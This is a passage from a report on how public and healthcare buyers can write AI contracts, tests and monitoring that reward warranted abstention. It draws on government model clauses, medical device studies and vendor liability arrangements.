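In the EU clauses, the vendor does most of the testing. The buyer can require the vendor to test the system in the buyer's own environment, and can audit the vendor once per calendar year and after any substantial modification. The buyer pays for the auditor. It also normally pays the vendor a reasonable fee for its costs, unless the audit shows that the vendor has failed to meet its obligations.

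After an audit, the buyer's report can set a reasonable deadline for fixing any defects, and a vendor that misses the deadline is in default. However, this applies when the vendor hasn't complied with "the obligations under this article", and that article is about audits. A vendor whose system guesses too often could argue that it cooperated fully with the audit and therefore can't be in default. The references to "defects" in the same paragraph support a broader reading, but the buyer can avoid the argument by replacing "this article" with "these clauses". The buyer also has to put any price deductions in the main contract.

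Australia's template gives the buyer more control. It has separate terms for standard products and for systems that the seller configures or builds, and the buyer may run its own tests on either kind. The buyer can then choose between two consequences. Under the first, the seller must get the buyer's written approval that the system has met the acceptance criteria, and the buyer may terminate if the seller doesn't get it. Under the second, the buyer may decide not to continue after the tests, and pays only what was due before the testing deadline.

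The second option protects a buyer that forgot to set a target for abstention, since the buyer can leave the contract without proving that the system failed. But a vendor can't configure its system to suit the buyer without knowing what the buyer cares about. The first option is better for a buyer that has worked out its limits, and the template's note on specifications advises buyers to be "as prescriptive as possible" about their AI requirements.

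The seller must also test the system, following the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025). For a configured or custom-built system, an optional phrase requires the tests to ensure fitness for the intended use, "including identifying hallucinations or model drift". This is the closest the testing terms come to abstention, but it would only oblige the seller to look for made-up answers, not to make the system decline the questions that produce them.

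The terms for standard products don't include that phrase. They also release the seller from specified testing duties for outputs based solely on the buyer's own inputs and configurations. This matters for a benefits assistant, because whether a question has an answer depends on the city's documents. A city that loads its rules into a standard product should therefore assume it will have to write unanswerable test questions and run them itself.

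Another optional term is too strict to use as written. It requires the seller to notify the buyer immediately if the system is "producing incorrect or harmful AI Outputs". For configured or custom-built systems, a further option appears to require the seller to stop the system immediately in the same circumstances. Read literally, that option would make even Vendor B, with 80 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, stop its system about once every 12 or 13 questions, and a seller could be sure of avoiding a stop only if its system declined every question.

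A buyer can keep the idea by adding a threshold. The contract could require the seller to notify the buyer when the error rate among answers in a graded sample exceeds the agreed cap, and to stop the system from answering questions about appeal deadlines after a single confirmed error. The system could keep answering questions about office hours while the seller looked for the cause.

Buyers of other products can adapt the agency's earlier model clauses. According to AGS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), the government published them on 17 March 2025 for custom-built AI and for services in which the seller may use AI, and buyers can also use them for software with integrated AI. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) added procurement guidance and a checklist in December 2025.

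### Japan's checklists and unanswerable questions

Japan's guideline is the most detailed of the four on what to ask a vendor. The Digital Agency first issued it in May 2025, and a revised version took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules bind officials, who must pass them on to vendors through specifications and contracts. Two checklists help officials do this.

None of the procurement checklist's 33 requirements concerns questions that the system can't answer. Several of the suggested measures call for a system that can refuse, but these are mostly policy refusals, prompted by harmful content, discrimination or use for the wrong purpose. A vendor could implement all of these measures and still supply a system that makes up facts, such as an income limit.

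Requirement 17 comes closest. It asks for "measures to prevent the output of false or mistaken information", and officials should normally include it. The checklist then suggests ways to meet it, some of which would work better than others on an unanswerable question:

| Suggested check | Likely effect on an unanswerable question |
|---|---|
| Put the same factual questions to a different model and see whether the outputs agree | If one model abstains and the other guesses, the disagreement doesn't show which was right |
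| Score how closely the output relates to the prompt | "You qualify" could score higher than "I can't tell from what you've told me" |
| Score whether the output is consistent with the passages the system retrieved | Could catch a made-up answer, since the passages wouldn't support it |
| Compare the retrieved passages with a correct answer | Works only if the tester has recorded that no answer exists |

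A ministry can improve these checks by adding unanswerable questions and recording "asks for the missing fact" or "passes the case to staff" as the correct response. It could do this without changing requirement 17, because the checklist's measures are examples and officials can add others.

Requirement 30 is for stable output. Two suggested checks are entering the same question several times and entering several questions with the same meaning. Either could have exposed the MyCity chatbot's changing responses about restaurant trash, but a system that gives the same wrong answer every time would pass both.

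The guideline also lets officials drop requirements that don't suit the project. For example, it suggests that the requirement on false information may be unnecessary for a system that staff use internally to search large numbers of documents. That seems unwise when the system writes answers instead of just listing documents. An official may be searching because they don't know whether the documents contain an answer, and might repeat an invented one to the public.

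The contract checklist is more cautious about what a vendor can promise. It says a contract can either set the expected quality or list the work the vendor must do to achieve it. It warns that a guarantee such as "accuracy of at least X" may be difficult, because the results depend partly on the underlying model and its training data. In such cases, it recommends that the buyer contract for technical support to improve the system instead.

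This could weaken a contract, since a vendor might do all the agreed work and still deliver a system that guesses. The checklist offers a useful compromise, however. It suggests that the buyer can treat some items as deliverables that the vendor must complete, including standing instructions that contain specified elements, test scenarios and parameter settings. A ministry could therefore require:

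- standing instructions that tell the system when to abstain and what to ask for
- a test set that includes unanswerable questions
- a record of the settings that control how readily the system answers

A vendor can hardly claim that these are beyond its control. The buyer should still ask for measured limits, because instructions alone didn't stop the models in the open-rubric experiment from answering too often. The vendor may find it easier to warrant a minimum abstention rate than to guarantee accuracy, since it can raise the rate by making the system more cautious. But more caution also increases over-abstention, as it did for Vendor B.

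The guideline also requires each ministry to judge whether a project is high-risk. A project may qualify if an error could seriously affect people's basic rights, or if staff don't check the output before it is used. The guideline gives the example of a system that sends automatic replies to emails without review. If a project is likely to be high-risk, the ministry must report to a government advisory board on how it plans to reduce risk and ensure quality.

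The form for this assessment has only two options for staff checks, depending on whether officials judge the output before use. A system that answers simple emails and hands the doubtful ones to staff fits neither option well. Under the guideline, ministries should not apply the categories mechanically, so an official could still tell the board that these hand-offs reduce risk.

### Relying on the reader to be cautious

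All three government texts give the people who read the output much of the responsibility for handling doubts about it. The EU clauses require measures that enable human overseers "to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the AI System". Australia's template contains almost the same words. Under Japan's model rules, staff should not use an output if they are unsure about it.

This makes sense for a caseworker who can look up the rule, but it does little for a resident at home who asked because they didn't know the answer. Even a caseworker needs some indication of which outputs to check, and abstentions provide it. Suppose the city's staff have time to handle 280 of every 1,000 questions. With Vendor A, they would have to check 280 responses at random. They would find about 90 of the 320 wrong answers and leave about 230 uncorrected. Vendor B's system abstains on 280 questions,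 which staff can then handle, leaving 80 wrong answers uncorrected.

As an example of an oversight requirement, the Australian template proposes that the system "provide multiple outputs for users" so that they can select the one they consider most accurate. This may help an expert drafting a letter, but it could make matters worse for a resident who hasn't stated their savings. The system could offer both "you qualify" and "you don't qualify", leaving the resident to choose between two guesses. The specification should limit this feature to staff, or require the system to ask for the missing fact first.

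The template also lets the buyer request an explanation of an individual output, including which changes to the input would have led to a different one. In the resident's case, the explanation would show that the answer depended on their savings, which would be more useful to know before the answer was given.

### Buying outcomes instead of features

The Open Contracting Partnership's cheat sheet advises agencies to "buy outcomes, not features" and to pay for measurable outcomes. It gives "Reduce documentation time by 40%" as a better requirement than voice-to-text transcription. This is generally good advice, because a vendor can deliver a feature that helps nobody. But abstention looks like a feature, and paying for many of the obvious outcomes would penalise it.

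Suppose the city asks for a 65% reduction in calls to its benefits office, and all 1,000 questions would previously have been calls. If everyone who gets an abstention or a wrong answer calls the office, Vendor A causes 320 calls and Vendor B causes 360. Vendor A meets the target with a 68% reduction, and Vendor B misses it with 64%. These percentages match the vendors' accuracy because, under these assumptions, only a right answer avoids a call. In practice, residents who don't notice an error won't call, so Vendor A will look better still.

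The city could choose a different outcome, such as the share of residents who have a correct answer within two working days, whether from the system or from staff. If staff resolve every hand-off correctly and nobody discovers a wrong answer in that time, Vendor A scores 68% and Vendor B 92%. A system that declined everything would score 100%, so the city also needs a cap on over-abstention. The city would also have to grade a sample of cases, since call records don't show who received a wrong answer.

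To keep agencies from paying for the wrong thing, the cheat sheet recommends a paid pilot before full deployment, real-world data instead of "controlled-environment benchmarks", and evaluation criteria that the agency writes before it reads the proposals. It also recommends that payments depend on both tested functionality and results after launch. It says humans must oversee the AI, because AI should assist workers and "not replace their judgment".

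These safeguards would help the city only if someone checked the answers. During a pilot, Vendor A's system would respond to everyone, and its usage figures would probably look impressive. The city should therefore have caseworkers grade a sample of the responses. It should also add some questions that closely resemble the real ones but can't be answered.

A contract that follows the advice to set "uptime, defect, and response targets with penalties" needs to define a defect. Otherwise, a vendor could deny that a fluent wrong answer is a defect, while the buyer's staff log each "I don't know" as one. The contract should count wrong answers and unwarranted abstentions as defects, but not warranted abstentions.

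Small buyers can also borrow ready-made terms. The Open Contracting Partnership lists several sources, including a template vendor agreement from the GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly American public agencies. The Partnership recommends keeping contracts short and clear. A short contract can still protect abstention, since the entry for Annex G takes only one paragraph.

The Open Contracting Partnership's cheat sheet also suggests asking vendors to show their product in use at a similar agency instead of in a demonstration. A buyer can then ask that agency how many questions the system declines, how often staff found that it should have answered instead, and how many wrong answers they have discovered. If the agency has only a resolution rate, the buyer will have to measure these in its own pilot.

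## How do healthcare buyers and regulators treat cases a system declines?

Some medical device developers already count the cases their systems decline, which puts these devices ahead of most other AI products. The best-documented example is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018, the agency recorded in its decision how many patients got no result and told clinics what to do with them. A hospital that buys a language model to draft clinical notes usually has no such decision, so it has to get the same facts through its contract.

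### The trial behind IDx-DR

IDx-DR works from four photographs, two of each eye. It reports that it has detected more than mild disease, that it hasn't, or that the images are too poor to use. The last result is an abstention. One algorithm checks the quality of the photographs, and another looks for disease only if they pass.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested a system developed by IDx on 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care practices. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm kept the software locked so that IDx couldn't alter it. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. If the system rejected a set, they could make up to three attempts, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and make up to three more. Specialists who didn't know the system's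 results graded more detailed images of the same patients, and their grades served as the correct answers.

Of the 852 patients with a specialist grade, 819 (96.1%) got a result from the system. It detected 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. After statistical adjustment, the published sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the test detects) is 87.2%, and the published specificity (the share of people without it whom the test clears) is 90.7%.

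Those figures leave out the 33 patients whose images the system rejected, ten of whom had the disease. Including them changes the unadjusted results as follows:

| How to count the 33 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| Count each one as an error | 173/208 = 83.2% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| Count each one as a referral to a specialist | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

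If declined cases count as errors, sensitivity falls below the trial's 85% goal, but not below the 75% that the trial was designed to rule out. If they count as referrals, sensitivity rises slightly, because a specialist would find the disease in the ten patients who had it. However, 23 people without the disease would also see a specialist.

The referral row applies only if clinics follow the instructions. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, states that a patient without a result should "always be immediately retested or referred to an eye care provider". It also warns that someone who gets no result even after eye drops may have sight-threatening disease or a cataract. In the trial, disease was at least as common among patients without a result (30%) as among the rest (24%), so treating "no result" as "nothing found" would have sent ten people home with untreated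 disease.

The same document contains something close to a minimum for coverage, since IDx's plan for testing the system with new operators required them to capture usable images from at least 80% of patients. The FDA also set conditions for this type of device, including testing under expected conditions of use and a label giving performance for each output, with confidence intervals. The decision summary lists 38 rejected patients and the published paper lists 33, although both give 96.1%, so a buyer should ask for the numerator and denominator as well as the percentage.

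### Results in ordinary clinics

Coverage was much lower at a German diabetes hospital. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 63.4% of 875 patients there got a result. The system rejected the images of 26.1%, and staff couldn't obtain images for the other 10.5%.

Much of this gap comes from how the hospital used the system. The researchers allowed no eye drops and no second attempt after a rejection. In the US trial, nearly a quarter of the patients with a result needed drops, so coverage without drops would have been roughly 73%. The operators' skill also mattered. The system rejected 47% of a medical student's images on the first day and none on the fourth, but 19% after a break of more than six months. Patients with small pupils or cataracts were also less likely to get a result, and patients who got no result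 were about 15 years older on average than those who did.

A vendor could therefore promise 96% coverage in good faith and deliver 63%. To make such a promise enforceable, the contract has to specify the camera, the use of drops, the number of attempts and the training, and state which of these the hospital must provide.

Most of the rejections seem to have been warranted. The system declined 5.1% of all available images even though ophthalmologists who later looked at them could make a diagnosis. It rejected 29% of the patients with images, so roughly one rejection in six was unnecessary in the ophthalmologists' judgement. In another 2.8% of cases, the system gave a result from images that the ophthalmologists considered unreadable.

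Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, followed 1,716 patients at the same hospital over a longer period, so the two studies probably share many patients. IDx-DR's sensitivity depended on how abstentions were handled. It was 90.2% among patients with a result, but 52.7% among all patients when those without a result counted as undetected. If the hospital had referred everyone without a result, sensitivity would have been 94%, and only 18 of the 313 patients with more than mild disease would have gone without a referral.

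The same study gives the best argument against a system that abstains so often. RetCAD, a competing product, gives every photograph a severity score, even when it flags the quality as too low. The researchers worked out what would happen if the hospital referred every patient who had a positive result or no result:

| System | Patients referred | Reduction in specialist examinations | Severe cases missed |
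|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 900 | 48% | 2 |
| RetCAD, manufacturer's threshold | 369 | 78% | 13 |
| RetCAD, lower threshold | 766 | 55% | 2 |

At the manufacturer's threshold, RetCAD saves far more work than IDx-DR but misses 11 more severe cases. With a lower threshold for referral, it misses the same number as IDx-DR and refers 134 fewer people. Letting the system score every image and referring anyone with the slightest sign of disease was therefore a safe alternative to abstaining on poor images. However, Poschkamp and colleagues acknowledge that the lower threshold may do worse elsewhere, because they chose it using results from these same patients.

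A system that almost never abstains may also be grading images it should decline. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a product that graded 99.5% of the eyes photographed at an Indian health centre (its coverage, in this report's terms). Human graders found 50 of the 686 eyes unreadable, but the product recognised only 8% of those as unreadable (its warranted abstention rate). It also detected only about a quarter of the cases of diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, though the study doesn't attribute this to the unreadable images.

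Referral does not guarantee an examination. In one US cohort included in the review *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, only 35.5% of patients screened with AI had a follow-up within three months, compared with 12% in the comparison group. A hospital that relies on referrals to make abstention safe should measure how many referred patients are seen.

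The results for IDx-DR's successor also depend on how ungradable eyes are counted. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, tested a version for a cheaper handheld camera. The system detected disease in 79.6% of affected eyes, or 64.5% if every ungradable eye counted as an error. The paper reports both figures, and the system told patients with ungradable eyes to see a specialist. It gave a result for 90.6% of eyes but 95.8% of patients, so a contract with a "95% coverage" guarantee has to specify whether that means eyes or patients.

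### Clearing only the normal chest X-rays

IDx-DR abstains when image quality is poor. Some chest X-ray systems instead clear the X-rays they are most confident are normal and abstain on the rest, which go to a radiologist. Vendor B's system would work similarly if the city let it answer only the questions it was most confident about.

In a Danish study, researchers ran a commercial tool on 1,961 chest X-rays from four hospitals, according to *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Radiologists had classified 1,231 as "remarkable", meaning they contained a finding worth reporting, and 730 as unremarkable. *AI Off-Label Tool Can Correctly Exclude Pathology Chest Radiographs* gives the share of unremarkable X-rays cleared at three threshold settings. The last three columns are approximate figures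 calculated from those shares.

| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | All X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays wrongly cleared | Error rate among cleared X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 9% | 1 | 0.7% |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 18% | 12 | 3.5% |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 21% | 25 | 6.0% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% doubles the number of X-rays that radiologists don't have to read. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears about 53 more, but nearly a quarter of those contain a finding. One finding that the tool missed only at the lowest setting was a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. A hospital that looked only at the difference between 99% and 98% might not realise how many of the additional X-rays were wrongly cleared.

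The tool's misses were also more often critical. When the researchers set it to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' original reports (87.2%), both missed the same number of remarkable X-rays, but the tool made critical misses on 2.2% of the 1,231 remarkable X-rays (about 27), compared with 1.1% (about 14) for the reports. RSNA quotes the lead researcher, Louis Plesner, as suggesting that radiologists consider the patient's circumstances and the tool doesn't. A contract that caps the number of errors should therefore set a separate, lower cap for critical ones.

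The error rate also depends on the mix of patients. Most of the Danish X-rays were remarkable, whereas *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share with disease in preventive screening at between 1% and 20%. If that share were 10% and the tool performed as it did in Denmark, the 98.0% setting would give an error rate of about 0.4% among cleared X-rays, compared with 6.0% in Denmark. A hospital therefore can't copy another hospital's threshold without checking how its own patients differ.

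*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent UK study, tested a commercial system for a year on 63,083 X-rays from five hospital sites. The trial was silent, meaning the results didn't affect patients' care. The system classified 12,422 X-rays (20%) as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where its classification differed from the radiologist's report and found 31 clinically significant misses.

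The researchers calculated a miss rate of 0.05% by dividing 31 misses by all 63,083 X-rays, but the system left four-fifths of those X-rays for radiologists to read. Among the X-rays it would have cleared, the miss rate was 0.25%, or one in 400. Both rates are correct, but a hospital deciding whether to trust a "normal" result needs the second. The system was also very cautious. With a specificity of 35%, it declined to clear about two-thirds of the normal X-rays.

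Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that UK hospitals can't yet let an AI system report X-rays on its own, because radiation regulations require a radiologist or other qualified person to sign each report. They point out that the profession has no standard definition of "normal", and that a smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a further scan even if the X-ray is clear. They suggest that, if the law changes, radiologists re-read a random sample of cleared X-rays, because otherwise nobody would notice what the system missed.

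### The Pieces settlement

Software that writes or summarises clinical notes is harder to measure than a test with three possible outputs. A note contains dozens of statements, and the software can invent one, leave one out or get one slightly wrong.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Healthcare Dive reports that it advertised error rates of under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and under one in 100,000 for "severe" ones. The two limits are equal, so a hospital would need the definitions of "critical" and "severe" to know how the claims differed. In September 2024 Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company. According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, Paxton alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and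 broke the state's consumer protection law.

The settlement doesn't establish that the figures were wrong. Pieces denies wrongdoing, stands by its error rate and paid no money. The company told HIPAA Journal that the agreement lasts five years and that the attorney general can cancel it after one.

Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces must either disclose clearly what its advertised metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. It must also tell customers about its products' known limitations and about misuses that could make the output less accurate or harm someone. None of these duties requires the software to mark a statement as uncertain or leave a gap when the record is unclear.

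By the Rule of 3, supporting a claim of fewer than one error in 100,000 takes about 300,000 checked outputs with no errors. If a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the check would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces' software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. That is more than enough to sample from, but the sampled summaries would still need checking. Automated checking would be faster, but any errors it missed would weaken the claim. If the checker caught 80% of severe errors, 300,000 clean results would support a rate below one in 80,000.

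Checking the 3,000 summaries needed to support a rate below one in 1,000 would take 250 hours, so a hospital could ask for a more modest claim that it can test.

Even a well-supported hallucination rate would not count omissions. A summary that omits a patient's penicillin allergy contains no hallucination, and a vendor could lower its rate by making the software leave out anything doubtful. The reader would then have no way to tell whether the patient has no allergies or the software left out a doubtful one. Abstentions in a note need to be visible, as in "Dose unclear, check with patient".

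A hospital can test for this with a version of the unanswerable twins. It records staged consultations, then covers one important fact, such as the dose of a drug, with noise. The software should mark the dose as unclear. Graders count how often it does so, how often it leaves the drug out without comment, and how often it supplies a dose that nobody could hear. They should also check the untouched recordings to catch software that marks everything as unclear.

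### What hospitals can ask vendors to disclose

HTI-1, a US federal rule published in January 2024, requires developers of certified health-record software to give users, such as hospitals, information about any predictive decision-support tool they supply. This includes the tool's known risks and limitations, the uses they caution against, and measures of performance, but not how often the tool declines a case. In December 2025 the US health department proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would remove these disclosure requirements. A hospital that wants the information should therefore list it in the contract, where a change in the rule won't affect it.

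In April 2025, NHS England published guidance on ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. It treats invented and missing content as risks that the organisation has to manage, and expects clinicians to check the notes before relying on them. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a membership body, issued voluntary guidance in September 2025. They advise hospitals to assess AI tools before use, monitor them afterwards and report safety problems confidentially.

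These documents give a hospital good reasons to ask about uncertainty and omissions, but none sets a minimum rate for flagging them. The advice to check every note is also less practical for summaries of long stays. A clinician who has just seen the patient can spot an invented symptom fairly easily, but a doctor reading a summary of a three-week hospital stay would have to go back through the record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. If the software reliably flags doubtful statements, the doctor can start with those.

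### Who pays when the system should have declined

Hospital contracts are usually confidential, so most evidence about them comes from lawyers' experience rather than a count of signed agreements. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises healthcare institutions, reports in its *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* that most AI vendors explicitly refuse to guarantee the accuracy of outputs, usually because of the "unpredictable nature of generative AI".

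Vendors often agree to indemnify the hospital, which means covering its losses from certain legal claims. But in *Liability Exposure for Vendor Extremely Difficult if AI Tool Used in ED*, Rashbaum, a lawyer who has litigated such clauses, warns that they may exclude malpractice and cover only claims about matters such as intellectual property. They may also limit the amounts and dates covered. For radiology, Nash and colleagues report that the instructions for commercial AI devices typically make the clinician responsible for every resulting decision.

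A vendor that pays nothing for wrong answers has little financial reason to make its system abstain. Suppose a wrong answer costs $1,000 and sending the case to a clinician costs $50. By Chow's rule, the hospital wants the system to answer only when the chance of error is below 5%. But the vendor earns $2 per answer and nothing for an abstention.

| Vendor's expected cost per wrong answer | Answering pays when the chance of error is below |
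|---|---|
| $0 | 100% |
| $40 | 5% |
| $1,000 | 0.2% |

A vendor with no liability earns most by answering everything. Under full liability, the vendor risks $1,000 to earn $2, so it declines cases the hospital would want it to answer. In this example, deducting $40 for each wrong answer would suit the hospital better than either arrangement. Full liability would give the right threshold only if the vendor earned $50 per answer, the amount each answer saves the hospital.

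By the same arithmetic, a generous indemnity may do less than it appears to. It pays out only if someone makes a claim, and many patients never learn that software contributed to their injury. Full indemnity would cost this vendor an average of $40 per error if one wrong answer in 25 led to a claim, but only $1 if one in 1,000 did. Stanford HAI's *Liability Risk Healthcare AI* (2024) analysed 51 court cases about physical injuries involving software and describes the case law as sparse, so neither side can predict the cost well.

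Vendors have reasonable arguments for limiting their liability. They can't examine the patient or control what staff enter in the record, and the clinician can overrule the software. One fault can also affect thousands of patients, which could bankrupt a small company and leave the hospital with a worthless indemnity. These are good reasons not to guarantee every answer, but vendors could still agree to a minimum rate at which the system will flag a missing dose.

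At least one developer has gone further. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, and calls the arrangement "innovative but exceptional". The manufacturer is unusually well placed to do this because its system answers one narrow question, declines poor images and has trial results that can be used to price the risk. The arrangement is consistent with the idea that liability encourages abstention, but doesn't prove it, because the system already checked image quality when the FDA reviewed it.

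Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) recommends assigning liability separately for inaccurate outputs, faulty integration, poor data from the provider and use outside the intended purpose. This is sensible, but a case where the system should have abstained can fall under two of these categories. If a patient's kidney results are missing from the record and the system recommends a normal dose anyway, the hospital will blame the output and the vendor will blame the data. The contract could settle this in advance by making the vendor responsible when the system could have detected the gap, and the hospital responsible when the data looked complete but was wrong.

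NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises hospitals that can't get an indemnity to use the buyer's market to bargain for information that helps with monitoring, adequate insurance for the developer, and a term that overrides disclaimers in the vendor's standard conditions. The monitoring information should include a log of abstentions, because without one a hospital can't show that the system used to decline a type of case it now answers.

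### What carries over to language models

Several practices from medical devices would work for language models with little change:

| Practice for devices | Equivalent for a language model |
|---|---|
| Report the share of patients with no result | Report coverage, with the numerator and denominator |
| Give sensitivity with and without ungradable patients | Give accuracy on all questions and the error rate among answers |
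| Tell clinics to retest or refer patients with no result | Name the team that takes each declined case, and track whether it responds |
| Test with ordinary staff under expected conditions | Test with users' own wording and the buyer's own documents |
| Run silently before affecting care | Compare the system's answers with staff decisions before showing them to users |

IDx-DR's separate quality check may be the most useful idea to copy. It decides whether the photographs are adequate before the diagnostic algorithm runs, so a confident diagnosis can't override it. In a benefits assistant, a similar check could look for a savings figure and ask for one if it's missing, before the language model writes anything. Ordinary software can check for facts that the rules always require, but not for every fact that might matter, so the model still has to recognise unusual gaps.

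The quality check also can't ensure a correct answer, and buyers should expect the same weakness in other systems. IDx-DR missed 25 patients whose images had passed, and it gave them the same output as healthy people. The chest X-ray tools address this with a confidence threshold, but a language model's confidence is harder to use, as the open-rubric experiment showed when models were overconfident at high penalties.

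A device with three outputs gives only one of them per case, but a language model writing free text can get the diagnosis right, omit an allergy and get a dose wrong in the same note. A single no-result rate would count that note as an answer. The hospital needs to choose the facts that matter most, such as drugs, doses and allergies, and record whether the software stated each one correctly, stated it wrongly, marked it as unclear or left it out.

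## What keeps abstention intact after the system goes live?

A system can pass its acceptance test and later stop abstaining without a breach of contract. Suppose Vendor B removes its confidence threshold a few months after launch, so the benefits assistant answers every question. Wrong answers rise from 80 to 350 per 1,000 questions, as in the earlier example, but a city that monitors only accuracy, coverage and hand-offs will think the service has improved.

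### Controlling changes

Vendors usually reserve the right to update their products, so the contract has to specify which changes need the buyer's agreement. Four matter most for abstention:

| Change | Why the system may start guessing | Protective term |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The new model may answer questions that the old one declined | Notice, access to both versions at once, a new acceptance test, and a right to keep the old version until the new one passes |
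| New instructions | "Always give a helpful answer" may override "ask for missing facts" | The buyer's written approval and a dated copy of every version |
| Lower confidence threshold | The system answers when it is less likely to be right | The buyer sets the threshold for each class of question |
| New search index | The search may return passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer | A new acceptance test, with the old index kept ready |

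A new model can also change what a threshold means, because a confidence score of 85% may no longer correspond to the same chance of being right. The city can let the vendor make urgent security fixes immediately, as long as the test is rerun afterwards.

Model versions are the hardest to control, because many vendors rent a model from a developer that decides when to retire it. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, in *Model deprecations*, publish these terms for generally available models:

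| Company | Minimum notice | What happens at retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months, or three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires less | The model stops, though some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | 60 days | The model stops |
| Microsoft | A date set at launch, 18 months ahead, and a reminder at least 60 days before it | Standard deployments move to a new model automatically, unless the customer opts out |

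A developer can shorten a notice period that appears only on its website. An older copy of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice, but customers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 61 days in autumn 2026. A buyer that needs more notice should put the period in its contract.

Microsoft's customers can usually test a replacement model for about 90 days before the switch, but its government clouds typically allow only 30. If a customer opts out of the automatic upgrade, the deployment stops working on the retirement date, which Microsoft won't extend. A city with enough staff might still prefer to opt out, since residents would then reach a caseworker instead of an untested model.

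Besides notice of harmful changes, the GSA clause requires contractors to use reasonable efforts to provide access to the successor model alongside the old one for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). If another company controls the old model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available.

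An overlap in questions also makes the city's test more sensitive. Suppose the old version abstains on 180 of 200 unanswerable questions and the new one on 170. If each version got different questions, two equally cautious versions would show a drop at least this large by chance about 7% of the time. If both got the same questions, the city can compare their responses question by question. Suppose the new version answered 12 that the old one declined, and declined 2 that the old one answered. Two equally cautious versions would show a split at least this lopsided toward answering by chance only about 0.6% of the time.

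Once the developer retires the old version, the vendor can no longer honour a right to keep it. The contract therefore needs a fallback for when no replacement passes in time, such as restricting the assistant to low-risk questions or letting the city leave without a fee.

The city should also control the threshold, preferably through software outside the model, because developers can remove settings. For example, in the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed three settings that control how randomly its models choose words.

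### Monitoring without punishing caution

Complaints are a poor guide to how well a system abstains. Suppose one in ten residents complains when the assistant declines a question, but only one in 50 complains about a wrong answer, because most residents never notice the error. Vendor B's assistant would then draw about 30 complaints per 1,000 questions. If it stopped abstaining, complaints would fall to about seven, while errors would more than quadruple.

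A log of declined cases gives the city better evidence. Each entry should record the question, the reason for abstaining, the passages the system retrieved, the versions and threshold in use, and the outcome of the case. The outcome matters most because it can reveal an over-abstention, as when a caseworker finds the answer in the city's rules.

The city can use coverage as an alarm because it can calculate coverage without grading any answers. With 1,000 questions a week, Vendor B's coverage of 72% would rise above 75% by chance in less than 2% of weeks. A rise that large should trigger an audit rather than a penalty, because the city may have caused it by publishing clearer rules.

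For the audit, staff can grade 100 random answers and 100 random abstentions each month. With Vendor B, they should find about 11 wrong answers, 64 warranted abstentions and 36 over-abstentions. The monthly report should show these three numbers separately, because a single "unresolved" figure would count a good request for missing information as a failure.

This sample measures over-abstention fairly well but provides only weak evidence about guessing on unanswerable questions. Only about three of the 100 answers would be to such questions, and by chance there could easily be none or six. The city's estimate of the warranted abstention rate could then be anywhere from 81% to 100%. Regular hidden tests with unanswerable twins would provide the missing evidence.

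### Staffing the hand-offs

If a city's staff can't keep up with the cases the system hands them, the city will come under pressure to let the system guess. Suppose the assistant sends staff 200 cases a day and each takes 12 minutes. That is 40 hours of work a day, which requires seven caseworkers if each has six hours a day for cases. Five caseworkers could handle only 150 cases a day, so after 20 working days the backlog would reach 1,000 and a new case would wait nearly seven working days.

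A longer wait also lowers the best threshold. If it raises the cost of delay on an eligibility question from $6 to $30, the threshold falls from 85% to 65%. It would then make sense for the system to guess more often, but only because the city had hired too few people.

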